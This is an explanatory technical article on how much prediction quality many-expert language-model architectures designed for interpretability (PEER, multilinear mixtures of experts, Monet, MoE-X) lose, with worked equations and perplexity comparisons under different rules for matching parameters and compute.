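# What many-expert architectures designed for interpretability cost in language-model performance

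## Experts, monosemanticity and what a fair comparison holds equal

A mixture-of-experts language model is a transformer, the standard neural network for text, in which some layers consist of many parallel subnetworks called experts. Each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through only a few experts, so the model can store far more weights than it uses at any one step. Most developers choose the design for this efficiency, but some researchers use it to make models easier to interpret. If the experts are numerous and small enough, each might handle a single concept that a person can recognise. The relevant designs are the multilinear mixture of experts, its successor Mixture of Decoders, Monet, MoE-X, and PEER (parameter-efficient expert retrieval), which was designed for efficiency.

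A many-expert model designed for interpretability may predict text less well than an ordinary one. The measured loss in prediction quality or benchmark accuracy depends on what the model and the baseline have in common. A model with a million experts can compare well with a dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) trained with the same amount of computation, but poorly with a dense model that takes up the same amount of memory.

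### Neurons, features and superposition

Attention layers in a transformer move information between tokens, and feedforward layers then process each token by itself. A feedforward layer takes in a vector x of d numbers and returns another vector of d numbers. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, write it as a sum over the layer's m hidden neurons:

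$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron i responds to inputs that align with its vector k_i, and adds a multiple of a second vector, v_i, to the output. The function f is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. By convention, m is four times d, and feedforward layers account for about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable concept. If every neuron were monosemantic, a researcher could read the state of the model off its neurons, but such neurons are rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and a researcher learns little from knowing that it is active.

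The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. (A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space.) In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions spread out like the points of a pentagon. Directions this close together interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and the occasional error does less harm than dropping a feature. Superposition makes individual neurons harder to interpret. *Towards a mathematical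 theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

It is still unclear how far this account holds for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

One response is to leave the model as it is and look for the feature directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It approximates each activation vector x as a bias plus a sum of directions,

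$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i(x) is its strength, which the SAE computes from x with one linear map and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Many of those features had a clear meaning where the neurons had none. But the method takes a second training run, and its reconstruction is only approximate. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, the paper that introduced MoE-X, add that SAEs often fail to account for all of a model's features.

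### From one wide layer to many experts

The alternative is to build a model with less superposition in the first place. Elhage and colleagues thought this would make a model with a fixed number of neurons perform much worse. But they also observed that the real constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons, and a neuron that handles German need not run on French text. If a model computed only the neurons that fire, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without adding computation. A mixture of experts partly does this, so they expected it to show less superposition than a dense model. They offered this as a reason to think competitive models without superposition are possible, but had only preliminary calculations to support it.

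In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts layer has M experts, each a small feedforward network with D hidden neurons. Expert j computes hidden activations z^(j) from the input and multiplies them by an output matrix W^(j). The router, a further matrix W_g, gives each expert a score. The layer keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and sets all other weights to zero. The output is a weighted sum over the top-k experts:

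$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j\, W^{(j)} z^{(j)}, \qquad \omega = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x))$$

Now move each weight ω_j inside, next to the activations it multiplies. Put the M output matrices side by side to form one wide matrix W, and stack the M scaled vectors ω_j z^(j) into one long vector z. The sum becomes

$$y = W z$$

which is the second half of an ordinary feedforward layer with MD hidden neurons. At most kD of them are non-zero for any token. So the layer is equivalent to a single feedforward layer that is very wide and very sparse, except that a router switches the neurons off in blocks and rescales those that remain. Liu and colleagues had derived the same identity two years earlier, and drew from it that the size of a block is a free choice. Conventional designs use blocks as large as a whole dense layer, but nothing in the mathematics prevents a block of one neuron.

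Width and sparsity should both reduce superposition. A wide layer has room to give a feature its own neurons, and when few neurons are active at a time, few can interfere with each other. Smaller experts should help further, because the router can combine them. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025), a theoretical paper about expressive power, gives an example that also applies here. Suppose a model must handle three topics in three languages. If only one expert is active per token, the model needs nine experts, one for each pairing of topic and language. If two smaller experts are active, it needs six, each representing a single topic or language.

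Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea in a toy model like Elhage's. They compressed 100 features with a dense model of 20 dimensions and with mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension, down to about one feature per dimension. The dense model reconstructed its input better at every level of sparsity, with an error roughly 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the mixtures with more experts came close. The mixtures therefore lost some capability even in this tiny setting, with total parameters equal. The result applies only to superposition, because a network can keep its features at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons if the features do not line up with the neurons.

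There are reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to language models. Yang and colleagues give two for the standard mixture of experts. The activations inside each expert are still dense, and the router learns only to improve prediction, which need not favour experts that are easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which led them to abandon the architectural approach. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four features, A to D, is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token.

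- If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens in the other cases. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron does better in this example, even though the example involves no superposition. Bricken and colleagues also did not get cleanly interpretable neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The example does depend on scarcity, since it has only one neuron for four features. A million experts should reduce that scarcity but may not eliminate it, because nobody knows how many features a language model would use if it had room.

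### What there is to hold equal

Total parameters are all the weights that a model must store. Active parameters are the weights it uses to process one token. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) spent on the whole training run, and it follows from the active parameters and the amount of text. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, count about two operations per active parameter for each token, plus a term for attention, and take training to cost three times as much as simply running the model. Attention aside, this gives

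$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A single layer is enough to show how much these quantities can differ. If the width d is 1,024, each hidden neuron has one incoming and one outgoing vector, with 2,048 weights in total. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the layer's total. The third layer below uses the dimensions that He (2024) chose for PEER's experts in *Mixture of A Million Experts*.

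| Layer of width 1,024, router excluded | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4,096 hidden neurons | 8.4M | 8.4M |
| 8 experts of 4,096 neurons, 2 active | 67M | 17M |
| 1,048,576 experts of one neuron, 128 active | 2.1B | 0.26M |

Beside the dense layer, the million-expert layer stores 256 times as many weights and uses one thirty-second as many per token. One could raise its active experts from 128 to 4,096 to match the dense layer's active parameters, but the total would remain 2.1 billion. One could instead cut the pool to 4,096 experts to match the total, and the active parameters would stay at 0.26 million. Matching both means storing 4,096 neurons and using all 4,096, which is the dense layer again. Training compute brings in a further variable. With 128 experts active, the layer could process 32 times as many tokens for the same number of operations, and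 the two models would then differ in how much text they had seen. (In a whole model the ratio is smaller, because attention and the other layers cost the same in both.)

The table leaves out the router, which hardly matters with eight experts. An ordinary router holds one vector of 1,024 weights per expert and uses all of them on every token. For 1,048,576 experts, that would be 1.07 billion weights, about 4,000 times as many as the active experts contain. PEER avoids this with product keys, which build all the expert addresses from two short lists. An ordinary router can add substantial overhead even with far fewer experts. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) calculate that one for 1,024 experts in each of eight layers would take up about 10% of their model's parameters.

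Granularity measures how finely a layer is divided, but the literature defines it in several ways. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term, divides the hidden size of the dense layer by the hidden size of one expert. A second definition, from He, divides the active parameters by the parameters of one expert, which gives the number of active experts. The two agree only if the active experts together are the same size as the dense layer. They give 1 and 2 respectively for the eight-expert layer in the table, and 4,096 and 128 for the million-expert layer. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of the first definition, so a smaller number means smaller experts.

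### Perplexity and loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Papers in this field mostly report perplexity, but differences in perplexity are hard to compare, because a gap of one point means much more at 5 than at 35. Taking the logarithm of the ratio solves this, since it gives the difference in loss directly:

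$$\text{loss}_1 - \text{loss}_2 = \ln\left(\frac{\text{perplexity}_1}{\text{perplexity}_2}\right)$$

The conversion puts results from different models on one scale, but it cannot correct for differences in test text or tokenizer.

Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, compares a conventional mixture with dense models matched on active and on total parameters. The mixture, trained on simple stories, had four experts, two of them active, with 14.77 million active parameters and 21.06 million in total. It reached a perplexity of 4.849. A dense model with almost the same active parameters did worse, at 5.231, a difference of 0.076 in log perplexity. A dense model with the same total parameters did better, at 4.763, a difference of 0.018. The order was the same in all three repetitions of the experiment.

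The choice of baseline matters more when each expert is a single neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained a model on Wikipedia text with 1,024 such experts per layer, 12 of them active, and got a perplexity of 33.93. Their dense model with equal active parameters scored 34.49, so the expert model's loss was lower by 0.016. Their dense model with equal total parameters scored 29.36, so the expert model's loss was higher by 0.145. The small lead is doubtful because two repetitions of the expert model with other random seeds scored 34.35 and 34.37. The dense model it beat also had only 12 hidden neurons per feedforward layer, a design they remark nobody would deploy. The larger dense model did about 93 times as much feedforward computation per token, which explains its lead.

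### What each matching rule favours

Equal training compute is the right rule for a developer who has a fixed number of processor hours and wants the best model they can train in that time. The standard method is the isoFLOP comparison, in which researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows, and compare the best result from each architecture. The rule favours sparse models because an inactive expert uses almost no computation. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 100 training runs, and under it a well-configured mixture trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many. The rule does not count memory. Li, Xuyang and colleagues note that the sparse model in such a comparison can have nearly 100 times the total parameters of the dense one.

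Someone who will run a model many times may care more about the computation for each token, in which case the comparison should match active parameters. This also favors sparse models, because the count ignores the extra capacity of their inactive experts. In over 2,000 training runs with active parameters matched, Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that quality kept improving as they added experts, even when a layer stored 128 times as many expert parameters as it used. The exceptions were the smallest models, with 10 and 20 million active parameters, where the dense baseline did better, apparently because training had been too short.

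Researchers disagree about whether active parameters are a good proxy for the resources needed to run a model. He argues that they are, because a system stores the full set of weights once, while the memory tied to active parameters grows with every token in the batch. Li, Xuyang and colleagues answer, in effect, that all the experts are stored in the processor's main memory and must pass through a connection with limited bandwidth before they can be used, so total parameters also slow the model down. Which consideration matters more probably depends on the hardware and on how many requests it serves at once.

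For a user whose limit is memory, such as the owner of a single graphics card, the fair comparison is at equal total parameters. This is the hardest test for a sparse model, because a dense model of the same size applies every weight to every token. Li, Xuyang and colleagues trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and over 50 of about 7 billion, and report that a mixture-of-experts model can still beat a dense model with the same total parameters, training compute and training text. The mixture uses less compute on each token, so it can go over the text more than once. The best share of active parameters in their 2-billion-parameter models was about 20%, compared with 0.012% in the million-expert layer above.

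All three rules compare an expert model with a dense one, so they mix the gain from having more parameters with any loss from dividing them finely. Li, Rothermel and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting a dense layer into two, four or eight pieces that were always active. Quality fell as the pieces got smaller, so the gains of their mixtures came from the added parameters. Their best expert size was a quarter to a half of the dense layer for models with 50 million active parameters, and an eighth or less at 300 million. Krajewski and colleagues saw loss fall steadily as they made experts smaller, down to a sixteenth, although in one small model the overhead of routing had by then outweighed the gain. A one-neuron expert in the layer above is 1/4,096 of the dense layer. If experts of that size are smaller than is best for prediction, the benefit of extra parameters can hide the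 loss in a comparison with a dense model. A comparison with a standard mixture of experts that has the same total and active parameters would reveal it.

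## PEER: a million one-neuron experts at equal training compute

PEER divides a feedforward layer as finely as possible, into experts of one neuron each. Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind designed it to get better predictions from a fixed amount of computation, not to make models interpretable. It is relevant here because Monet builds on its routing method and because it is the most direct test of how a million tiny experts affect perplexity.

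### How the layer finds its experts

Each expert in PEER is a single neuron, one term of the sum that an ordinary feedforward layer computes. PEER adds a low-compute way to pick the few experts that a token needs.

A learned matrix, the query network, turns the token's vector x into a query of d numbers. Every expert has a key of the same length, and its score is the inner product of that key with the query. The k experts with the highest scores then run, as in any mixture of experts. The search is the difficult part because scoring N separate keys takes about Nd multiplications.

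Product keys make the search cheap. PEER stores two lists of √N half-keys, each d/2 numbers long, and every pairing of a half-key from one list with a half-key from the other is the key of one expert. Two lists of 1,024 therefore address 1,048,576 experts. The search has five steps:

1. Split the query into two halves.
2. Score the first list against the first half of the query, and the second list against the second half.
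3. Keep the k best half-keys in each list.
4. Form all k² pairings of these and add their half-scores. Each sum is exactly the score of one full key.
5. Keep the k highest sums.

Suppose a layer has 16 experts, two lists of four half-keys, and k = 2. If the half-scores are 5, 2, 1 and 0 in the first list and 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the second, the top two from each list combine into four candidates with scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5. The layer uses the experts that score 9 and 8.

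This shortcut always finds the true top k experts. Suppose an expert's first half-key is not among the k best in its list. Then k other half-keys in that list score at least as high, and pairing each of them with the expert's second half-key gives k other experts that score at least as high. The same argument applies to the second list.

Step 2 scores 2√N half-keys of length d/2, which takes √N × d multiplications. He allows another k²d for the candidates, so the number of multiplications falls from O(Nd) to O((√N + k²)d). With 1,048,576 experts and k = 16, the factor in front of d drops from 1,048,576 to 1,280. The router is less flexible as a result, because it builds all its million scores from 2,048 half-scores and can't raise one expert's score without also raising the scores of others that share a half-key with it.

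PEER runs several of these searches in parallel. Each search, or head, has its own query network and retrieves its own k experts, but all heads share the same pool of experts and the same half-keys. The layer then sums their outputs. If each head retrieves one expert, h heads form a small feedforward layer of h neurons, assembled for that token. He argues that this uses parameters more efficiently than a conventional mixture of experts, in which experts can't share neurons.

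Very small experts save computation only if the queries are also short, because the query networks run in full on every token. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026), a paper on more efficient routing, adapted a public implementation of PEER whose default query length equals the model's width. With that default, a width of 1,024 and eight heads, the query networks would hold 8.4 million weights, which is as many as a whole dense feedforward layer and 32 times as many as 128 active experts.

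### The scaling law behind the design

The case for one-neuron experts came from the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to their training runs. It predicts the loss L from total parameters P, training tokens D and granularity G:

$$L = c + A(G)\,P^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta}, \qquad A(G) = a + g\,G^{-\gamma}$$

The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other terms shrink as the model grows and is trained on more text, and higher granularity reduces the middle term.

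He reasoned that a designer should raise P and G while holding down the active parameters. Under his definition of granularity, raising G with the active parameters fixed requires smaller experts, and the smallest possible expert is one neuron.

Judging by the fitted constants, most of the gain comes well before that point. With g = 2.1, γ = 0.58 and a = 18.1, A(G) is 20.2 at a granularity of 1, 18.5 at 16 and 18.2 at 128. A(G) cannot fall below 18.1, so a granularity of 16 gives 80% of the possible improvement over a granularity of 1. Krajewski and colleagues included the constant a because they assumed that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one with the same total parameters.

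PEER also lies well outside the range of the data. Krajewski and colleagues tested granularities from 1 to 16, in layers that stored 64 times as many weights as a dense layer but used about the same number per token. PEER uses 128 neurons per token where a dense layer would use thousands. The formula gives a reason to try PEER's design but can't predict how well it will perform.

### Perplexity at equal training compute

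He ran isoFLOP comparisons at two budgets, 6×10^18 and 2×10^19 FLOPs, on C4, a large collection of web text. The dense baselines varied in depth, width and number of attention heads. To make the sparse models, He took each dense model and replaced the feedforward layer in its middle block, for example the sixth of twelve. There were three kinds of replacement:

- PEER, with 1,024² experts and eight heads that each retrieved 16 of them, so 128 experts were active;
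- a mixture of 128 experts, each as large as the dense layer it replaced;
- product-key memory, the older design that introduced this kind of search, which retrieves fixed vectors instead of neurons. It had 1,024² vectors and eight heads that each retrieved 32.

The table gives the perplexity of the best model of each kind. A negative loss difference means a lower loss than the dense model's.

| Model | C4 perplexity, 6×10^18 FLOPs | Loss against dense | C4 perplexity, 2×10^19 FLOPs | Loss against dense |
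|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 0 | 18.31 | 0 |
| Mixture of 128 experts | 21.41 | −0.108 | 17.12 | −0.067 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | −0.084 | 17.36 | −0.053 |
| PEER | 20.63 | −0.145 | 16.45 | −0.107 |

At equal training compute, PEER showed no loss of capability. It outperformed the dense model at both budgets and had the lowest perplexity on the four other text collections that He tried. Its lead over the mixture of 128 experts was steady on C4, at 0.037 and 0.040, but varied across the other collections. At the larger budget, it ranged from 0.03 on Curation Corpus to 0.23 on Lambada, a test of word prediction that depends on a long passage.

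PEER's lead over the dense model shrank by about a quarter when the compute budget rose. One possible reason is that the pool stayed at a million experts while the rest of the model grew. Two budgets are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than those used for commercial models.

He then varied the size of the pool and kept 128 experts active. Perplexity on C4 was 23.47 with 16,384 experts, 22.55 with 65,536, 21.47 with 262,144 and 20.64 with 1,048,576. The last figure almost equals the 20.63 in the table, so these runs presumably used the smaller compute budget. If so, the loss with 16,384 experts was only 0.016 lower than the dense model's, and enlarging the pool lowered it by another 0.129. The experts were the same size in every run. PEER's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its stored parameters, and dividing the layer into single neurons makes it computationally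 feasible to search so many.

He also tried 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 active experts per token from the full pool. Perplexity generally fell as the number rose, though by less each time. The best number of heads rose with the number of active experts. He warns that more active experts also take up more memory on the device.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

Total parameters differ most. At a width of 1,024, the PEER layer is 256 times the size of the dense layer it replaces. He used 128 experts in the mixture so that its models would cover the same range of sizes as PEER's, but individual models still differ in size. If a dense layer has the usual four hidden neurons per unit of width, the PEER and mixture layers are the same size only at a width of 2,048. PEER stores twice as many parameters as the mixture at 1,024 and four times as many at 512, which may explain some of its lead.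 Product-key memory is at a similar disadvantage, because it stores one vector per address and PEER stores two.

The experiment also changed only one layer. A researcher who wants to read a whole model off its experts would need to replace every feedforward layer, and memory makes that hard. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Monet*, calculate that a million PEER experts at a width of 2,048 take 4.3 billion parameters per layer. A model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need about 103 billion more for its experts. (Monet avoids this by assembling its experts from shared parts, so that its parameters grow with the square root of the number of experts.)

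The mixture's routing method also complicates the comparison. In most mixtures each token picks its experts, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. He used expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens, so all experts do equal work. He says this generally outperforms the usual method, which suggests that the baseline was reasonably strong.

But under expert choice, the experts that process a token depend on which other tokens are competing for them, including some that may come later in the text. The routing can therefore leak information about the words that the model is supposed to predict. If the evaluation used the same routing, the leak would lower the mixture's perplexity, and PEER's true lead would be larger than the table shows. If the evaluation instead selected experts for each token separately, the mixture would be using a routing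 rule it had not trained with, which would probably raise its perplexity and make PEER's lead look larger than it is.

### Tests by other groups

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained PEER models as baselines for their own memory design. They used 768² experts, about 590,000, and trained each model on a trillion tokens, far more than in He's experiments. Models built on the same dense base needed nearly the same computation per token. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

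| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 134M | 0.13B | 7.7 | 0.91 | 62.13 |
| PEER on the 134M base | 1.04B | 16.34 | 2.46 | 67.25 |
| Dense, 373M | 0.37B | 17.68 | 2.58 | 67.47 |
| Mixture of 8 experts on the 373M base | 1.83B | 19.94 | 3.99 | 68.88 |
| PEER on the 373M base | 1.58B | 26.39 | 5.10 | 70.19 |
| Dense, 720M | 0.72B | 24.85 | 3.77 | 71.33 |

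At equal computation per token, PEER beat the dense model easily, and the smaller PEER model came close to a dense model that used almost three times as much. When memory is the limit, the dense model does better. The dense 720M model stores about 30% fewer parameters than the smaller PEER model but beat it on all three tests, including by 8.5 points on TriviaQA and 4 on PIQA. However, it used about five times as much computation per token.

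PEER's lead over the mixture is harder to interpret because Berges and colleagues changed the mixture's routing rule between training and evaluation. They trained it with expert choice but evaluated it by sending each token to its single best expert. They also observed that their own memory layers, which share one pool, helped in up to three places in the network but hurt performance beyond that, because each one replaced a dense layer. This is some reason to doubt that He's one-layer result would hold in a model without dense feedforward layers, although a PEER model with a separate pool in every layer would also gain parameters with each replacement.

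Wong and colleagues came closer to isolating how much very small experts hurt performance. They compared PEER with MoRE, their own mixture of experts with a router that needs less computation, and matched total parameters and computation per token. Each MoRE layer had 1,792 experts of 56 neurons, four of them active. Each PEER layer had 150,544 experts of one neuron, 448 of them active. After a billion training tokens, PEER had a perplexity of 24.17 and MoRE 24.13, a difference of less than 0.002 in loss.

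The near-tie is weak reassurance because the test was poor at detecting differences. In the same test, a standard mixture with less than a fifth of MoRE's total parameters scored 24.26, a loss only 0.005 higher than MoRE's. When Wong and colleagues trained that mixture and MoRE on 40 billion tokens, the gap grew to 0.10. A billion tokens were evidently too few to show the benefit of five times the parameters, so they may also have been too few to show any harm from one-neuron experts.

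The difference in training time was much clearer. On the same four processors, PEER took 390 minutes, MoRE 26 and the standard mixture 20. Graphics processors are fastest when they apply one block of weights to many tokens at once, but PEER fetches a scattered set of vectors for each token. In a test of a single layer, PEER was 5 times slower than MoRE on a batch of 4,096 tokens and 71 times slower on a batch of 262,144. Wong and colleagues wrote a special routine that nearly doubled the speed of the expert step, but a large gap remained. Xu Owen He, who designed PEER, had acknowledged that an efficient version might need specialised code. Better code may narrow the gap, but for now PEER compares much less favourably for a developer who pays by the processor-hour than the isoFLOP comparison implies.

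### From many experts to interpretable ones

He's paper doesn't measure interpretability, but it does count how many experts the model uses. On held-out C4 text, the million-expert model retrieved 99.8% of its experts at least once, and 100% after He added a normalisation step to the queries. Usage was still uneven, with a divergence from equal use of 1.06, which corresponds to about 363,000 experts used equally. An expert in regular use can still be polysemantic, so these figures can't show whether any expert represents a recognisable concept. Interpretability scores for PEER come from a later experiment with small chess models.

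*Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report on the forum LessWrong, builds on PEER and Monet and tries to make such experts interpretable. The goal is a model whose own experts resemble the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts after training. The model has a two-level router and several pools of many tiny experts, and up to 12 experts per layer can be active for each token. The models tested had fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. Without supervision, the pools specialised in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations.

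The author asks how much training efficiency such a design loses but gives no figure and names no baseline, so the report can't yet be used to estimate the loss in capability. The author is equally cautious about the benefit, calling interpretability by construction "the guiding vision, not a property I've demonstrated." A pool that handles biomedical text is far broader than a single concept, and knowing when an expert is active does not reveal what it computes. The author also wants to see the design work at 8 billion parameters or more before trusting that it scales.

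A commenter on the report raised a problem that also applies to PEER. If one expert alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird", then superposition has moved from neurons into combinations of experts, and someone who studied the experts one at a time would miss it. The commenter argued that training for prediction encourages this, because a model can always lower its loss by packing more meanings into combinations. One suggested remedy was to stop lowering the loss at a chosen level and let the remaining training favour sparsity, deliberately giving up some capability.

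The author agreed that 12 active experts could form such codes, and PEER's 128 could form far more. The author proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more or less often than if they were independent. That test would find suspicious pairs but also harmless ones, since an expert for hospitals and an expert for doctors should often be active together even if each has a single clear meaning.

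## Multilinear mixtures of experts and Mixture of Decoders: many experts from factorised weights

A multilinear mixture of experts runs every expert on every token and stores them all together in compressed form, whereas PEER stores a million separate experts and runs a few of them on each token. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced the design in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), mainly for vision models, and also trained small language models with it. Because the layer uses all its weights on every token, it can match the dense layer it replaces in total parameters, active parameters and computation per token all at once, which a standard mixture can't do.

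Some of the same researchers introduced Mixture of Decoders a year later. It also compresses its experts' weights, but it replaces a layer of an already trained language model, so the measured performance loss means something different.

### All the experts in one tensor

An expert in the multilinear layer is a single matrix, not a small feedforward network. If the layer takes in I numbers and returns O numbers, each expert has I × O weights. Stacking the matrices of all N experts gives a three-way array, or tensor, in which w_nio is the weight that expert n applies between input i and output o. A router G scores the experts, a function called entmax turns the scores into weights a_n, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs:

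$$a = \mathrm{entmax}(G^\top x), \qquad y_o = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{I} a_n\, w_{nio}\, x_i$$

Entmax is a relative of softmax that can make some of the weights exactly zero. In one common version, an expert with score s_n gets the weight

$$a_n = \max\left(\tfrac{s_n}{2} - \tau,\ 0\right)^2$$

where τ is whatever threshold makes the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and this version of entmax gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

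Top-k routing also produces zero weights, but abruptly. If two experts near the cut-off swap ranks, one replaces the other and the output jumps. Under entmax, an expert's weight shrinks smoothly to zero, so the router can learn by ordinary gradient descent. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues did not need the training penalty that many mixtures use to spread inputs evenly across experts. The zeros make it easier to see which experts contributed, but they save no computation.

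### The CP factorisation

For the first linear map in a feedforward layer of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, 256 full-size experts would need 604 million weights. The whole model has 124 million. The layer avoids this with a CP factorisation, which builds the tensor from R simple components. Component r has one number for each expert (p_rn), one for each input (q_ri) and one for each output (s_ro):

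$$w_{nio} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} p_{rn}\, q_{ri}\, s_{ro}$$

Substituting this into the layer equation and regrouping the sums gives

$$y_o = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{rn} a_n\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{I} q_{ri} x_i\right) s_{ro}$$

The first bracket measures how much the weighted experts together use component r, and the second measures how strongly the input matches that component. Their product scales the component's output vector. The layer never builds the full tensor, so it stores R(N + I + O) weights instead of NIO and needs about one multiplication per stored weight.

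Take a layer with three experts, two inputs, two outputs and two components:

| | Expert numbers p | Input numbers q | Output numbers s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Component 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, −1 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the router weights the experts 0.5, 0 and 0.5. For component 1, the brackets are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 3 + 1 = 4, so it contributes 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 0). For component 2, the brackets are 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so it contributes 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). The output is their sum, (6, 4). Running the experts separately gives the same output, since expert 1 returns (4, 0), expert 3 returns (8, 8), and their average is (6, 4).

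The factors in this toy layer hold 14 numbers and the full tensor only 12, so the method saves nothing at that size. In the GPT-2 example, 576 components reduce the 604 million weights to 2.36 million, exactly as many as one dense matrix of that shape.

### What the experts have to share

A CP layer saves parameters because its experts share the same R components and differ only in how much of each they use. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction, so an expert's rank, the number of independent directions it can carry from input to output, can't exceed R. With 576 components, each expert in the GPT-2 example can carry at most three-quarters of the 768 directions that a full matrix could. At a fixed parameter count, adding experts leaves room for fewer components and lowers this limit further.

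Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore offer a second version, based on a tensor-ring factorisation. It gives every expert, input and output a small matrix of its own, and obtains each weight by multiplying three of them and summing the diagonal of the result:

$$w_{nio} = \mathrm{trace}(P_n\, Q_i\, S_o)$$

Here P_n has size R₁ × R₂, Q_i has size R₂ × R₃ and S_o has size R₃ × R₁. The layer stores R₁NR₂ + R₂IR₃ + R₃OR₁ weights. In their experiments R₁ and R₂ are both 4, so an additional expert costs 16 weights, compared with R in the CP version. The experts can have a rank of up to 4R₃. Applying these formulas to the GPT-2 example, with the parameters of one dense matrix and the router left out, gives the following limits:

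| Experts | Highest possible rank, CP | Highest possible rank, tensor ring |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 576 | 612 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 604 |
| 16,384 | 116 | 544 |

The tensor ring keeps the rank high but restricts the experts in another way. Writing out the trace shows that every expert is a weighted sum of the same 16 matrices, and the 16 entries of P_n are the weights. The router's choice among 256 experts can therefore affect the output only through 16 numbers, and quite different sets of experts can have the same effect. Someone who interprets these experts one by one would be describing mixtures of a much smaller set of parts. (Monet also shares weights between experts, but in a different way.)

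The router also limits the number of experts, because it still needs one vector for each. With 256 experts it has 196,608 weights, about 4% of a GPT-2 feedforward layer. With 16,384 it would have 12.6 million, more than twice as many as the whole dense layer. The factorisation reduces the number of weights needed to store the experts, but not the weights or computation needed to score them. PEER's product keys solve that problem.

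### Training from scratch at equal parameters

To measure how much performance the design loses, Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with both linear maps in every feedforward layer replaced by multilinear ones. Each layer had 256 experts. They did the same with MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from feedforward layers, using 64 experts per layer and the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They chose the ranks so that each model had nearly the same number of parameters as its dense baseline. Because every weight is used in every step, the models also match their baselines in active parameters and nearly match them in number of operations.

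| Model | GPT-2, validation loss | MLP-Mixer, accuracy | MLP-Mixer, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.876 | 70.31% | 18.5M |
| Tensor ring | 2.886 | 71.26% | 18.3M |
| CP | 2.893 | 71.29% | 18.6M |

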